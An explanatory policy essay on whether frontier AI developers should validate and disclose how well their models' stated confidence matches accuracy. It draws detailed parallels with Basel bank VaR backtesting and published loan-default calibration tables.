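# Should frontier AI developers be required to validate and disclose uncertainty calibration?

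## What calibration means and what a duty to validate it would contain

A forecaster is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, rain should fall on about 70% of the days when it forecasts a 70% chance of rain. The same test applies to a language model that attaches a degree of certainty to its answers. Banks have faced a version of this test since the 1990s. Their regulators require them to compare predicted losses and defaults with actual ones, submit their models to independent experts, and publish some of the results. It is an open policy question whether companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models (models usable for many tasks that the developer does not choose in advance) should have a similar duty. They would have to check whether a model's confidence can be trusted and disclose the findings.

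The case for a duty to validate calibration starts from how people read answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people hard trivia questions with only the opening words of an AI answer, and asked whether they would rely on it or look the matter up. Participants relied on openings such as "I'm certain it's" nearly 90% of the time, and chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time when the opening hedged. They relied on openings with no marker of confidence as much as on explicit claims of certainty. In a second version, with feedback after every question, participants who saw five confidently wrong answers early on did worse later, averaging 86% on the rounds where the hedging was accurate, against 98% for people who had instead seen five needlessly hedged right answers. The experiment was small and in English, but *Humans overrely on overconfident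 language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) also found a high risk of overreliance in French, German, Japanese and Mandarin.

Software also acts on confidence estimates, and the cost of errors in those estimates can be calculated. Suppose an AI agent can either carry out its own decision or pass it to a human. A wrong decision costs $c_w$ and a human review costs $c_\ell$. If the agent is right with probability $p$, acting costs $(1-p)\,c_w$ on average, so acting has the lower expected cost only when $p$ exceeds $1 - c_\ell/c_w$. If mistakes cost four times as much as reviews, the threshold is 75%. An agent that overstates its chances by 12 points will act when its true chance is as low as 63%, at an expected cost of about one and a half reviews. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) sets out this cost model and proves that the expected cost rises with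 the size of the bias in either direction, since an underconfident agent hands over work it could have done. The paper also tests eight AI models on recorded human decisions such as loan approvals, inferring each model's confidence from how readily it acted. The AI models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition.

### Calibration, accuracy and resolution

Take a model that answers 200 questions and gives one of three confidence levels each time. The figures are invented.

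| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 78 | 78% | 12 points too confident |
| 70% | 60 | 39 | 65% | 5 points too confident |
| 50% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 points too cautious |

Calibration is a property of the groups. A single wrong answer at 90% confidence does not show miscalibration, because one in ten such answers should be wrong, but 22 wrong out of 100 does. A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis against the share of right answers on the vertical axis, with one point for each group. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. In this example, the 90% and 70% points lie below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence, and the 50% point lies above it.

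Accuracy is separate from calibration. The model in the table is right 69.5% of the time, and that would be true whatever confidence it had stated. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several models the same chart-reading quiz. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro stated almost identical average confidence, 97.9% and 97.8%. The first got 97.1% of the answers right and the second 84.3%, but a user who saw only the stated confidence could not have detected that difference.

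Resolution is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) points out that a calibrated model can have no resolution. A model that states 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone judge a particular answer. The usual measure of resolution is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). In the studies of factual questions that the paper reviews, AUROC is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. The paper also simulates a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. To reduce its errors to 5% by withholding the least confident answers, the model must also withhold 52% of its right answers if its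 AUROC is 0.71, and about 28% if it is 0.85. A duty that covered calibration alone would therefore leave out much of what makes a confidence figure useful.

### Two scores

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the table into one number. It sorts $N$ answers into $B$ groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and weights the gap by the group's size $n_b$:

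$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b\bigr|$$

For the invented model, that is (0.5 × 12) + (0.3 × 5) + (0.2 × 5) = 8.5 points. The result depends on how the tester defines the groups, and small groups make it noisy.

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

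$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A Brier score of 0 is perfect, and a wrong answer at full confidence scores 1. The invented model scores 0.212. When every answer in a group carries the same confidence, the score equals the calibration error (the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy), minus resolution (how far each group's accuracy departs from the overall accuracy), plus a term that depends only on the overall accuracy. Here the calibration error is 0.0085 and the resolution is 0.0084. The model's confidence levels partly separated its right answers from its wrong ones, but its overconfidence cancelled the benefit, so it scored about the same as if it had stated its overall accuracy, 69.5%, every time.

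The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by issuing the forecast they actually believe, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. The proof for the Brier score takes one line. If the true chance of being right is $q$ and the forecaster states $p$, the expected score is

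$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. With a true chance of 70%, honesty costs 0.21 and a claim of certainty 0.30. Drop the square and use the plain distance between forecast and outcome, and the ranking reverses: honesty costs 0.42, certainty still 0.30, and exaggeration pays. A regulator who picks the wrong score can reward the very thing the rule is meant to discourage.

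However, the Brier score mixes calibration with the other two terms, so a low score does not by itself establish good calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options each. Someone who guesses at random and states 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Five of the models did worse than that, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question got 70.5% right and scored 0.105, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's 0.103, although that model got 82.7% right.

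A case from mathematics shows all of these quantities varying independently. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve, give a probability for each, and then try to resolve them. They removed 13, mostly because the problems were already solved or badly posed. For the remaining 87, the model's average stated probability of success was 61.7%, and it solved nine (10.3%).

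| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The ECE is 0.513 and the Brier score is 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a flat 50% forecast on every problem would score. But the AUROC is 0.714, and the model solved problems it rated at 75% or more over three times as often as the rest. A mathematician deciding where to use computing time would therefore have benefited from the model's ranking but been badly misled by its probabilities. Some of the miscalibration comes from the study's design. The model picked its own problems and kept only those it rated above 50%, which selects for overestimates and leaves its low forecasts untested.

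In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the average confidence of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of the same family, was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. Most of the other leading models of July 2026 were within about six points, whereas the worst of the June models had been overconfident by 29. On questions about a folder of financial documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, according to Sánchez, though that test had only 41 questions. Newer models also differ in whether they are overconfident or underconfident. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that, when naming who wrote a text, Anthropic's Claude models were underconfident, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated 43% confidence on average and was right 5% of the time. A model's calibration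 therefore depends on the kind of task, and a single figure for the model means little unless the tasks are reported with it.

### Where a language model's confidence can be read

Unlike a weather forecaster, who issues a probability, a language model issues text. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three places to look for the model's confidence.

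The first is the arithmetic that produces the text. A model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given everything before it. If the $T$ tokens of an answer have the probabilities $a_1, a_2, \dots, a_T$, the probability of the whole answer is their product:

$$P(\text{answer}) = a_1 \times a_2 \times \cdots \times a_T$$

Testers often take the $T$-th root of an answer's probability so that long answers do not look unsure just because they are long. An answer's probability is the probability that the model writes those exact words, which need not be the probability that they are true. If a model could phrase a correct answer in five ways, it spreads its probability over all five. The probability also depends on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five open models fixed and changed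 only the preceding text. Average token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers.

Stated confidence is what a model writes when a prompt asks how sure it is, as a percentage or in words such as "almost certain". Anyone with ordinary access can collect it. The remaining signal is behaviour, meaning that the model hedges, expresses doubt or abstains (declines to answer). Users often see only this signal, and evaluators need a convention to score it. *ConfidenceBench*, for instance, counts a refusal as a random guess at 25%, because leaving refusals out would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better than they are.

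These signals can disagree. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, compared them in four models on 1,000 factual questions. ECE ran from 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence and from 0.03 to 0.11 for token probabilities. The comparison favours the token probabilities because the researchers had first rescaled them on a separate set of questions to reduce ECE. Stronger evidence that the signals differ is that each helped predict when a model would abstain, even after the researchers had accounted for the other. Kim and Kang found that changing the text before the answer reversed which signal had the lower ECE in 8 of 20 settings.

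Some of the information in a model's internal state about its own reliability never reaches the reader. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reads an internal estimate of accuracy and steers the stated confidence to match it, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured the loss among readers. For three older models, token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' explanations managed about 0.6, and longer explanations made them more confident but no better at spotting errors. A duty to validate only token probabilities could therefore certify a signal that never reaches users. There is a stronger case for validating stated confidence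 and behaviour, with token probabilities as a diagnostic.

### The four parts of a duty

The duty would fall on frontier developers. California's SB 53 defines these as developers that train models using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and it imposes heavier obligations on those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. The duty would have four parts, which a law can combine in different ways.

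The developer first measures calibration by running the model on questions with known outcomes, recording its confidence and computing a score. A requirement only to "measure calibration" would let the developer choose the tasks, the confidence signal, the score and how to treat refusals, and the results above show that each of these choices can change the conclusion.

Independent validation means that somebody outside the team that built the model repeats the measurement or challenges its assumptions. Bank supervisors use the term "effective challenge" for critical review by people with enough competence, independence and standing to force changes. Outsiders can easily test stated confidence. *ConfidenceBench* did so with about 9,000 queries through the developers' ordinary commercial interfaces, which required no one's permission. Token probabilities are harder to get because many commercial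 interfaces restrict them, and outsiders cannot test a model before its release unless the developer gives them access.

Developers can disclose calibration results to a regulator or to the public, and each serves a different purpose. A regulator can also receive the test questions themselves, which lose their value once developers can train on them. Publication lets customers compare products and outsiders catch errors, but only if the figures come with the tasks and methods behind them. Customers currently get little of this information. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports accompanying nine recent model families.

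The last part is a consequence for failure. At the mildest, the developer would have to explain the result. Stricter rules could require it to warn users, fix the model before release, limit certain uses, or pay a fine. Those stricter rules need a pass mark, and the right mark depends on how serious a mistake would be. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's threshold is 75% when an error costs four times as much as a human review and 98% when it costs fifty times as much, so a gap of a few points that hardly matters for film recommendations could matter a great deal for drug doses. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know which of these uses its customers have in mind.

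## The Basel backtest of banks' daily loss estimates

Every evening, a bank with a trading business forecasts its value-at-risk (VaR), a loss that its own model predicts it will stay within on a given share of days, usually 99%. A bank that reports a one-day VaR of $20 million at 99% should lose more than $20 million on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. Supervisors call such a day an exception. VaR is a probability forecast that the bank makes about 250 times a year at the same confidence level and can check the next day, so counting the exceptions is a simple calibration test.

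The count matters because VaR determines how much capital the bank must hold. In January 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree on international standards, amended its rules so that banks could use their own models to calculate the capital they need against trading losses. In simplified form, the requirement was

$$\text{capital} = m \times \text{average ten-day VaR}, \qquad m \ge 3.$$

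A bank with an average ten-day VaR of $50 million needed $150 million of capital. If its model had produced $40 million, it would have needed $120 million. The bank chose the model, knew its positions far better than any supervisor, and saved money when the model's output was low. Many banks already compared their daily results with their VaR for their own purposes. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) made that comparison compulsory for banks using their own models and tied the multiplier $m$ to the result. Capital depends on ten-day VaR, but the test uses one-day VaR because a large trading bank changes its positions so much in ten days that a ten-day comparison would mean little.

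### Counting exceptions over 250 days

Every quarter the bank counts its exceptions over the previous 12 months, about 250 trading days. Suppose the model's VaR truly covers a share $c$ of days, and an exception on one day makes an exception on another neither more nor less likely. The probability of exactly $k$ exceptions is then

$$P(k) = \binom{250}{k}(1-c)^k\,c^{\,250-k}.$$

An accurate model has $c = 0.99$ and averages 2.5 exceptions a year. It will produce exactly five in 6.7% of samples, through bad luck alone. A supervisor who rejects models at some fixed number of exceptions will therefore reject some good ones, and raising the number lets more bad ones through. The committee's paper gives the error rates:

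| Reject the model at | Accurate model (99%) rejected | 98% coverage passes | 97% coverage passes | 95% coverage passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more exceptions | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 or more | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

With the cut-off at seven, the supervisor almost never rejects an accurate model but passes a model with 97% coverage more than a third of the time. Those passes matter because 97% coverage is considerably worse than 99%. If daily results follow a normal distribution, a 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations and a 97% VaR is 1.88, so a bank with 97% coverage reports a VaR about a fifth too low, and its capital falls in proportion.

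More data would reduce both kinds of error. Over 1,000 days, a cut-off of 18 exceptions would reject an accurate model less than 2% of the time and pass a 97% model less than 2% of the time. But 1,000 trading days take four years, and by then the bank has different positions and probably a different model. The committee chose 12 months as a compromise between sample size and regular testing. A tester of language models can get a larger sample by asking more questions.

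### Three zones and a rising multiplier

Since no single cut-off kept both errors low, the committee rejected a pass mark and defined three zones. The yellow zone, which later texts call amber, starts at five exceptions, the smallest number that an accurate model would stay at or below at least 95% of the time. The red zone starts at ten, where that probability reaches 99.99%. The table shows the 1996 multipliers beside those in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the current international standard.

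| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Chance that an accurate model has this many or fewer | Multiplier, 1996 | Multiplier, current standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Green | 8.11% | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 1 | Green | 28.58% | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | Green | 54.32% | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 3 | Green | 75.81% | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 4 | Green | 89.22% | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | Yellow | 95.88% | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Yellow | 98.63% | 3.50 | 1.76 |
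| 7 | Yellow | 99.60% | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | Yellow | 99.89% | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | Yellow | 99.97% | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 99.99% (for ten) | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The newer multipliers are lower because they apply to a different and usually larger measure of risk, but they also rise by a third from green to red. The size of the steps reflects how far a model appears to underestimate losses. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model's loss estimate covers 98% of days instead of the intended 99%. Under a normal distribution, the 99% loss is about 1.14 times the 98% loss, so raising the multiplier from 3 to 3.4 roughly restores the capital that an accurate model would have required. Extreme losses are more common in real trading than under a normal distribution, and the committee took this into account when it set the later steps.

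Under the 1996 paper, a bank in the yellow zone has its multiplier raised unless it can show that its model is sound. The burden of proof therefore falls on the bank, which has the information, and it must document and explain each exception. The increase should apply if the exceptions come from faults in the integrity of the model, such as a branch abroad reporting its positions wrongly or a programmer dividing by 250 instead of 225. If markets became more volatile than anyone's model had predicted, the supervisor may decide not to apply it. In the red zone the increase is automatic. The paper allows for a sudden shift in markets that produces many exceptions with a single cause, but only "under the most extraordinary circumstances". For severe faults, the supervisor can withdraw permission to use the model.

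The number of exceptions does not reflect their size or timing. With a VaR of $20 million, a loss of $21 million and a loss of $200 million each count as one exception, although the supervisor may consider the difference when deciding on a penalty. Five exceptions put the bank in the same zone whether they occur in a single week, which suggests that the model reacts too slowly to changing markets, or are spread over a year, which may be chance.

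### Actual and hypothetical results

A bank calculates VaR for the positions it holds at the close of business, assuming it will not trade the next day. In practice it does trade, and it also earns fees, so the "loss" in the test can mean two things. Actual profit and loss is what the bank made or lost. Hypothetical profit and loss is what it would have made or lost if it had kept the previous evening's positions unchanged.

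The choice between hypothetical and actual results can change whether a day counts as an exception. If a bank with a VaR of $10 million loses $11 million on its positions but earns $2 million in fees, its total loss is $9 million. A test that includes the fees finds no exception, even though the positions lost more than the VaR. A badly timed trade during the day can have the opposite effect, creating an exception that the model was never meant to predict. Hypothetical results test the model's arithmetic, while actual results test whether VaR is a good guide to what the bank stands to lose, which is closer to what a depositor or shareholder cares about.

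In 1996 the committee urged banks to develop both tests and let national supervisors choose which to emphasize. *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management* (Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson, 2011) found that most banks were still validating their models on figures that included fees and intraday trading, and that this could lead supervisors to accept faulty models. The current standard fixes most of this problem. It excludes fees and commissions from both measures of the daily result, counts the exceptions under each, and uses the higher count. A day for which the bank cannot produce a VaR or a result also counts as an exception, so missing data cannot lower the bank's count.

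### Overstated VaR in calm years, understated VaR in the crisis

The first studies found that banks set VaR higher than the test required. In *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, Berkowitz and O'Brien (2002) examined daily VaR and trading results for six large US banks from January 1998 to March 2000. Most of the banks had fewer exceptions than 99% coverage implies. They also fitted a standard statistical model of changing volatility to each bank's daily profits and losses, with no information about its positions. This simple model forecast losses at least as well as the banks' elaborate ones, and achieved similar coverage with lower VaR on average. In the terms of the previous section, the banks' forecasts were underconfident and had little resolution, since they adjusted poorly between quiet and dangerous periods.

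*Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?* (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) studied Canada's six largest commercial banks over 7,354 trading days and found only two exceptions, where accurate models would have produced about 74. It estimated that individual banks had overstated their VaR by between 19% and 79%, and attributed this partly to deliberate caution and partly to the way banks combined the risks of different businesses. If two desks each have a VaR of $10 million and their results are independent and normally distributed, their combined VaR is about $14 million, because they rarely have very bad days at the same time, but a bank that adds the two figures reports $20 million.

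As markets became turbulent, UBS reported 29 exceptions for 2007 and 50 for 2008, although an accurate model would be expected to produce two or three a year. *An Evaluation of Bank Measures for Market Risk Before, During and After the Financial Crisis* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017) found the same reversal at a group of large US banks. Their VaR was highly conservative before the crisis, but during it they had too many exceptions, which came in clusters. The paper's simple volatility models, which give more weight to recent days, did better in both periods. This points to an unintentional cause. A bank that estimates VaR from several years of market history will keep reporting low figures for months after a calm period ends, and high figures for months after a turbulent one.

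Slow models do not explain all the exceptions. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, followed 18 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2012. When a bank's equity capital fell, it had substantially more exceptions in the following quarter, and the pattern was stronger at banks with large trading operations and in periods of stress across the financial system. A bad market could cause both the fall in capital and the exceptions, so the researchers also used the jump in the Basel multiplier between zones, which changes how much a bank gains from reporting a low VaR. They found that banks' behaviour changed with that incentive. This evidence is indirect, since nobody observed a bank deciding to understate its VaR, but slow models alone cannot easily explain it.

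The multiplier schedule partly explains why the same test coincided with errors in both directions. The next table combines the error rates with the multipliers to give the average capital requirement for banks that hold identical positions but report different VaRs. It assumes normally distributed results and a supervisor who applies the 1996 schedule mechanically.

| True coverage of the reported "99%" VaR | Reported VaR (accurate = 100) | Average multiplier | Capital required (accurate = 100) |
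|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 133 | 3.00 | 131 |
| 99% | 100 | 3.05 | 100 |
| 97% | 81 | 3.63 | 96 |
| 95% | 71 | 3.95 | 91 |

A bank gains slightly by understating its VaR, even after the penalties, and because the multiplier is capped at 4, it gains more the larger the understatement. A bank that reported half its true VaR would hold a third less capital than an honest one, even in the red zone. The saving would also be immediate, while the exceptions that raise the multiplier would accumulate over the following months. The deterrent to large understatement is the supervisor's power to reject the model. A bank can also lower its VaR by switching models, as JPMorgan did for one portfolio in 2012.

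By the same arithmetic, caution looks irrational, because moving from 99% to 99.9% coverage raises capital by 31% and saves an average penalty of only 0.05 on the multiplier. The Canadian banks therefore cannot have inflated their VaR to avoid the multiplier, and must have had other reasons or used crude methods. One plausible explanation is that a bank with plenty of capital loses little when the requirement rises, because it already holds more than the minimum. An exception, however, has to be explained to the supervisor and, if the bank publishes its VaR, is visible to investors. When capital runs short, the requirement starts to bind and a low VaR becomes valuable. Healthy banks would then overstate their VaR and weak ones would understate it, which is consistent with the findings, although none of these studies tests the whole explanation directly.

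The test also put no pressure on banks that overstated their likely losses. An accurate model has an 8.1% chance of a year without exceptions, so one such year doesn't show that a bank is overstating. The chance of four in a row is only about 1 in 23,000, yet a bank with that record stays in the green zone throughout. This is reasonable for a supervisor worried about bank failures, since too much capital is less dangerous than too little. But it makes the test a one-sided measure of calibration, because a bank can get a perfect score with estimates that are far too high.

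### Tests for each trading desk

After the 2008 crisis showed that banks had held too little capital against trading losses, the Basel Committee rewrote the market risk rules. It published the new framework, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), in 2016 and a revised version in 2019. Capital now depends on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days, so the size of extreme losses counts. The backtest still counts VaR exceptions, so supervisors don't test the quantity that sets capital. Expected shortfall is awkward to test. Gneiting (2011), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, proved that no scoring rule makes an honest forecast of expected shortfall alone always the best one.

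The larger change is that each trading desk must now qualify separately. When one test covered the whole bank, a bank could pass with a poor model for one business if its models for others were cautious. Under the current standard, a desk loses the right to use its model if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at 99%, or more than 30 at 97.5%. An accurate model would average 2.5 exceptions at 99% and about six at 97.5%, so these limits are generous. By the 1996 paper's probabilities, a desk whose "99%" VaR really covers 97% of days would stay within the 12-exception limit 96% of the time, and one whose VaR covers 95% would do so about half the time. A desk that fails must calculate its capital with the standardised approach, a formula written by supervisors that usually results in a higher capital requirement. The whole bank must stop using models if qualifying desks account for less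 than 10% of its market risk capital.

Backtesting takes a year to gather even weak evidence, and it can miss a model that leaves out a source of risk that happened to stay quiet. The profit-and-loss attribution test looks for such omissions directly. A desk prices its positions with detailed systems that the traders use, while its risk model typically relies on a simplified version with fewer inputs. The test feeds the market movements of each of the past 250 days through the risk model and compares the result with the desk's hypothetical profit and loss, using two statistics:

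- Spearman correlation ranks the days from worst to best under each method and measures how well the rankings agree. It must be above 0.80 for the green zone, and below 0.70 the desk is in the red zone.
- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 20% of days show a loss of more than $1 million in the traders' systems and 30% do in the risk model, the gap at that point is 0.10. It must be below 0.09 for green, and above 0.12 is red.

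A desk with one red result must use the standardised approach until it returns to green and meets the backtesting limits again. Unlike the backtest, this test does not use a stated probability. It checks whether the model represents the desk's positions properly, so a model could pass and still give a VaR that is far too low.

The attribution test has proved hard to set correctly. A desk that hedges almost all its risk has tiny daily profits and losses, so small differences in pricing or data can dominate them and lower the correlation, while an unhedged desk with a cruder model passes easily. Firms told the British supervisor that the tests did not always separate good models from poor ones, and the European Commission concluded that some failures were not necessarily due to faults in the models.

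### The rules in late 2026

The European Union has twice postponed the new market risk rules, which are now due to apply from 1 January 2027. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), adopted on 4 June, would make the attribution test a monitoring exercise until the end of 2029. Banks would still run the test, but a desk that failed could keep its model. Banks whose requirements would rise under the new rules could also choose to apply a multiplier that offsets the increase for three years. The act does not change the count of exceptions. After its adoption, it still had to pass scrutiny by the European Parliament and the Council before it could apply (LexBlog, 2026).

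In the United Kingdom, most of the new capital rules also start on 1 January 2027, but those for internal models start a year later. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *CP9/26* (2026), a consultation paper dated 19 June, proposes that the attribution test be non-binding for the first three years instead of only the first year. The consultation closed in September.

The United States is further behind, and its banks still use the older framework, in which exceptions move the multiplier between 3 and 4. On 19 March the three federal bank regulators proposed a replacement (Federal Reserve, *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework*, 2026). Under the proposal, the standardised measure would become the default, and banks could use models only for desks with prior approval, subject to quarterly tests of accuracy and conservatism (Simpson Thacher, *Basel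 III Endgame Evolution*, 2026). On 1 December the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman: Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year*, 2026).

The US regulators present their proposal as a way to streamline capital requirements and align them better with risk. The European Commission and Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) attribute much of their own delay and relief to uncertainty about foreign rules, above all those in the United States, because they do not want their banks to face stricter rules than foreign competitors. Banks can also avoid the requirements for internal models, because using a model is voluntary. The PRA found that "a surprisingly small number of firms" planned to adopt one under the new rules, and it is easing several requirements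 partly for that reason. *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reported in October that the EU's temporary relief had done little to encourage banks to use models. Risk managers quoted a month later in *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026) expected further reform to bring only a small increase, limited to a few desks. Supervisors can demand extensive evidence about a model only while the saving in capital is worth the cost of producing it, because otherwise the bank will use the standard formula and the supervisor will have no model to test.

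## Predicted and actual loan defaults: the table banks must publish

For most banks, lending is a bigger risk than trading, and regulators let large banks use their own forecasts there too. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, which the Basel Committee introduced in 2004, a bank estimates a probability of default (PD) for each borrower. This is the chance that the borrower will default within a year, which usually means falling more than 90 days behind on payments. The estimate then goes into a formula that sets the bank's capital requirement for the loan:

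$$K = \text{LGD} \times \left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{PD}) + \sqrt{R}\;\Phi^{-1}(0.999)}{\sqrt{1-R}}\right) - \text{PD}\right] \times M$$

The formula assumes that borrowers' fortunes depend partly on the state of the economy, with a correlation of $R$. The term in large brackets is the share of borrowers that would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse ($\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution). Subtracting the PD leaves the defaults above the average. LGD is the share of a loan that the bank loses after a default, and $M$ adjusts for the loan's length.

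For a company with a PD of 1%, $R$ is about 19%, and the default rate in the very bad year is 14%. If the loan runs for two and a half years and the bank would lose 40% of it in a default, the bank needs about $6.6 million of capital for every $100 million lent. With a PD of 0.5%, it needs $5.0 million. Halving the PD estimate cuts the required capital by about a quarter, so the bank has the same kind of incentive to understate risk as with VaR. PD forecasts are also harder to check than VaR forecasts, because the outcome is known after a year instead of a day.

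### One row of the table

The public part of the check is a table called template CR9. The Basel Committee's *DIS40 Credit risk*, the international standard for what banks publish about their lending, requires banks that use the IRB approach to complete it every year. It belongs to their "Pillar 3" reports, the part of the Basel rules that relies on disclosure to the market. HSBC's *Pillar 3 Disclosures at 31 December 2025*, from the group's main Asian bank, has this row for companies of middling credit quality:

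| Column | What the bank reports | HSBC's entry |
|---|---|---|
| a. Portfolio | Type of borrower | Companies |
| b. PD range | The band of estimates | 0.75% to under 2.50% |
| c. External rating equivalent | Matching grades from rating agencies | BB+ to BB− (S&P) |
| d. Weighted average PD | Larger exposures count for more | 1.38% |
| e. Arithmetic average PD | Every borrower counts once | 1.46% |
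| f. Number of borrowers | At the start and end of the year | 8,159 and 9,303 |
| g. Defaults in the year | Number of borrowers | 66 |
| h. New borrowers among the defaults | Borrowers with no loan at the end of the previous year | None |
| i. Average historical default rate | Mean of the annual rates over at least five years | 0.68% |

The calibration test compares the average PD in column e with the actual default rate, because both count every borrower equally. Column d instead weights borrowers by the amount lent. HSBC's average PD of 1.46% across 8,159 companies predicts 119 defaults. It had 66, a rate of 0.81%.

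Put together, the rows form the same kind of table as the invented one for a language model in the first section, with real money depending on it:

| PD band | Average PD | Borrowers | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Average historical rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.15% | 0.09% | 5,607 | 5 | 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.15–0.25% | 0.22% | 2,961 | 7 | 1 | 0.03% |
| 0.25–0.50% | 0.37% | 3,155 | 12 | 8 | 0.16% |
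| 0.50–0.75% | 0.63% | 3,038 | 19 | 5 | 0.24% |
| 0.75–2.50% | 1.46% | 8,159 | 119 | 66 | 0.68% |
| 2.50–10% | 4.11% | 2,519 | 104 | 47 | 1.64% |
| 10–100% | 18.88% | 288 | 54 | 21 | 12.16% |

HSBC's estimates have good resolution, since the historical default rate rises from each band to the next, but they are too high in every band. The bank's PDs implied about 320 corporate defaults in 2025, but 148 companies defaulted. HSBC describes its models as "generally conservative", and the table supports that for companies.

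The mortgage rows are less reassuring. In the band from 0.15% to 0.25%, HSBC had 120,300 accounts with an average PD of 0.19%, which predicts about 229 defaults, but it recorded 331. Column h shows that 38 of these were new loans, which the forecast at the start of the year did not cover. The other 293 still exceed the prediction by more than a quarter, a gap that a single figure for the whole bank would have hidden.

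The Basel template has a flexible format. In the European Union, the European Banking Authority's *Disclosure of the use of the IRB Approach to credit risk* fixes the probability of default (PD) bands and forbids banks to alter them, so a bank can't choose groups that make its results look better. The EU version also has a separate column for the observed default rate. For 2025, the Dutch bank ING reported 71,515 mortgage borrowers in its 0.50% to 0.75% band, with an average PD of 0.59%. Only 0.41% of them defaulted that year, but the band's historical average default rate was also 0.59%. A reader with only the 2025 figure would have concluded that ING was overestimating the risk.

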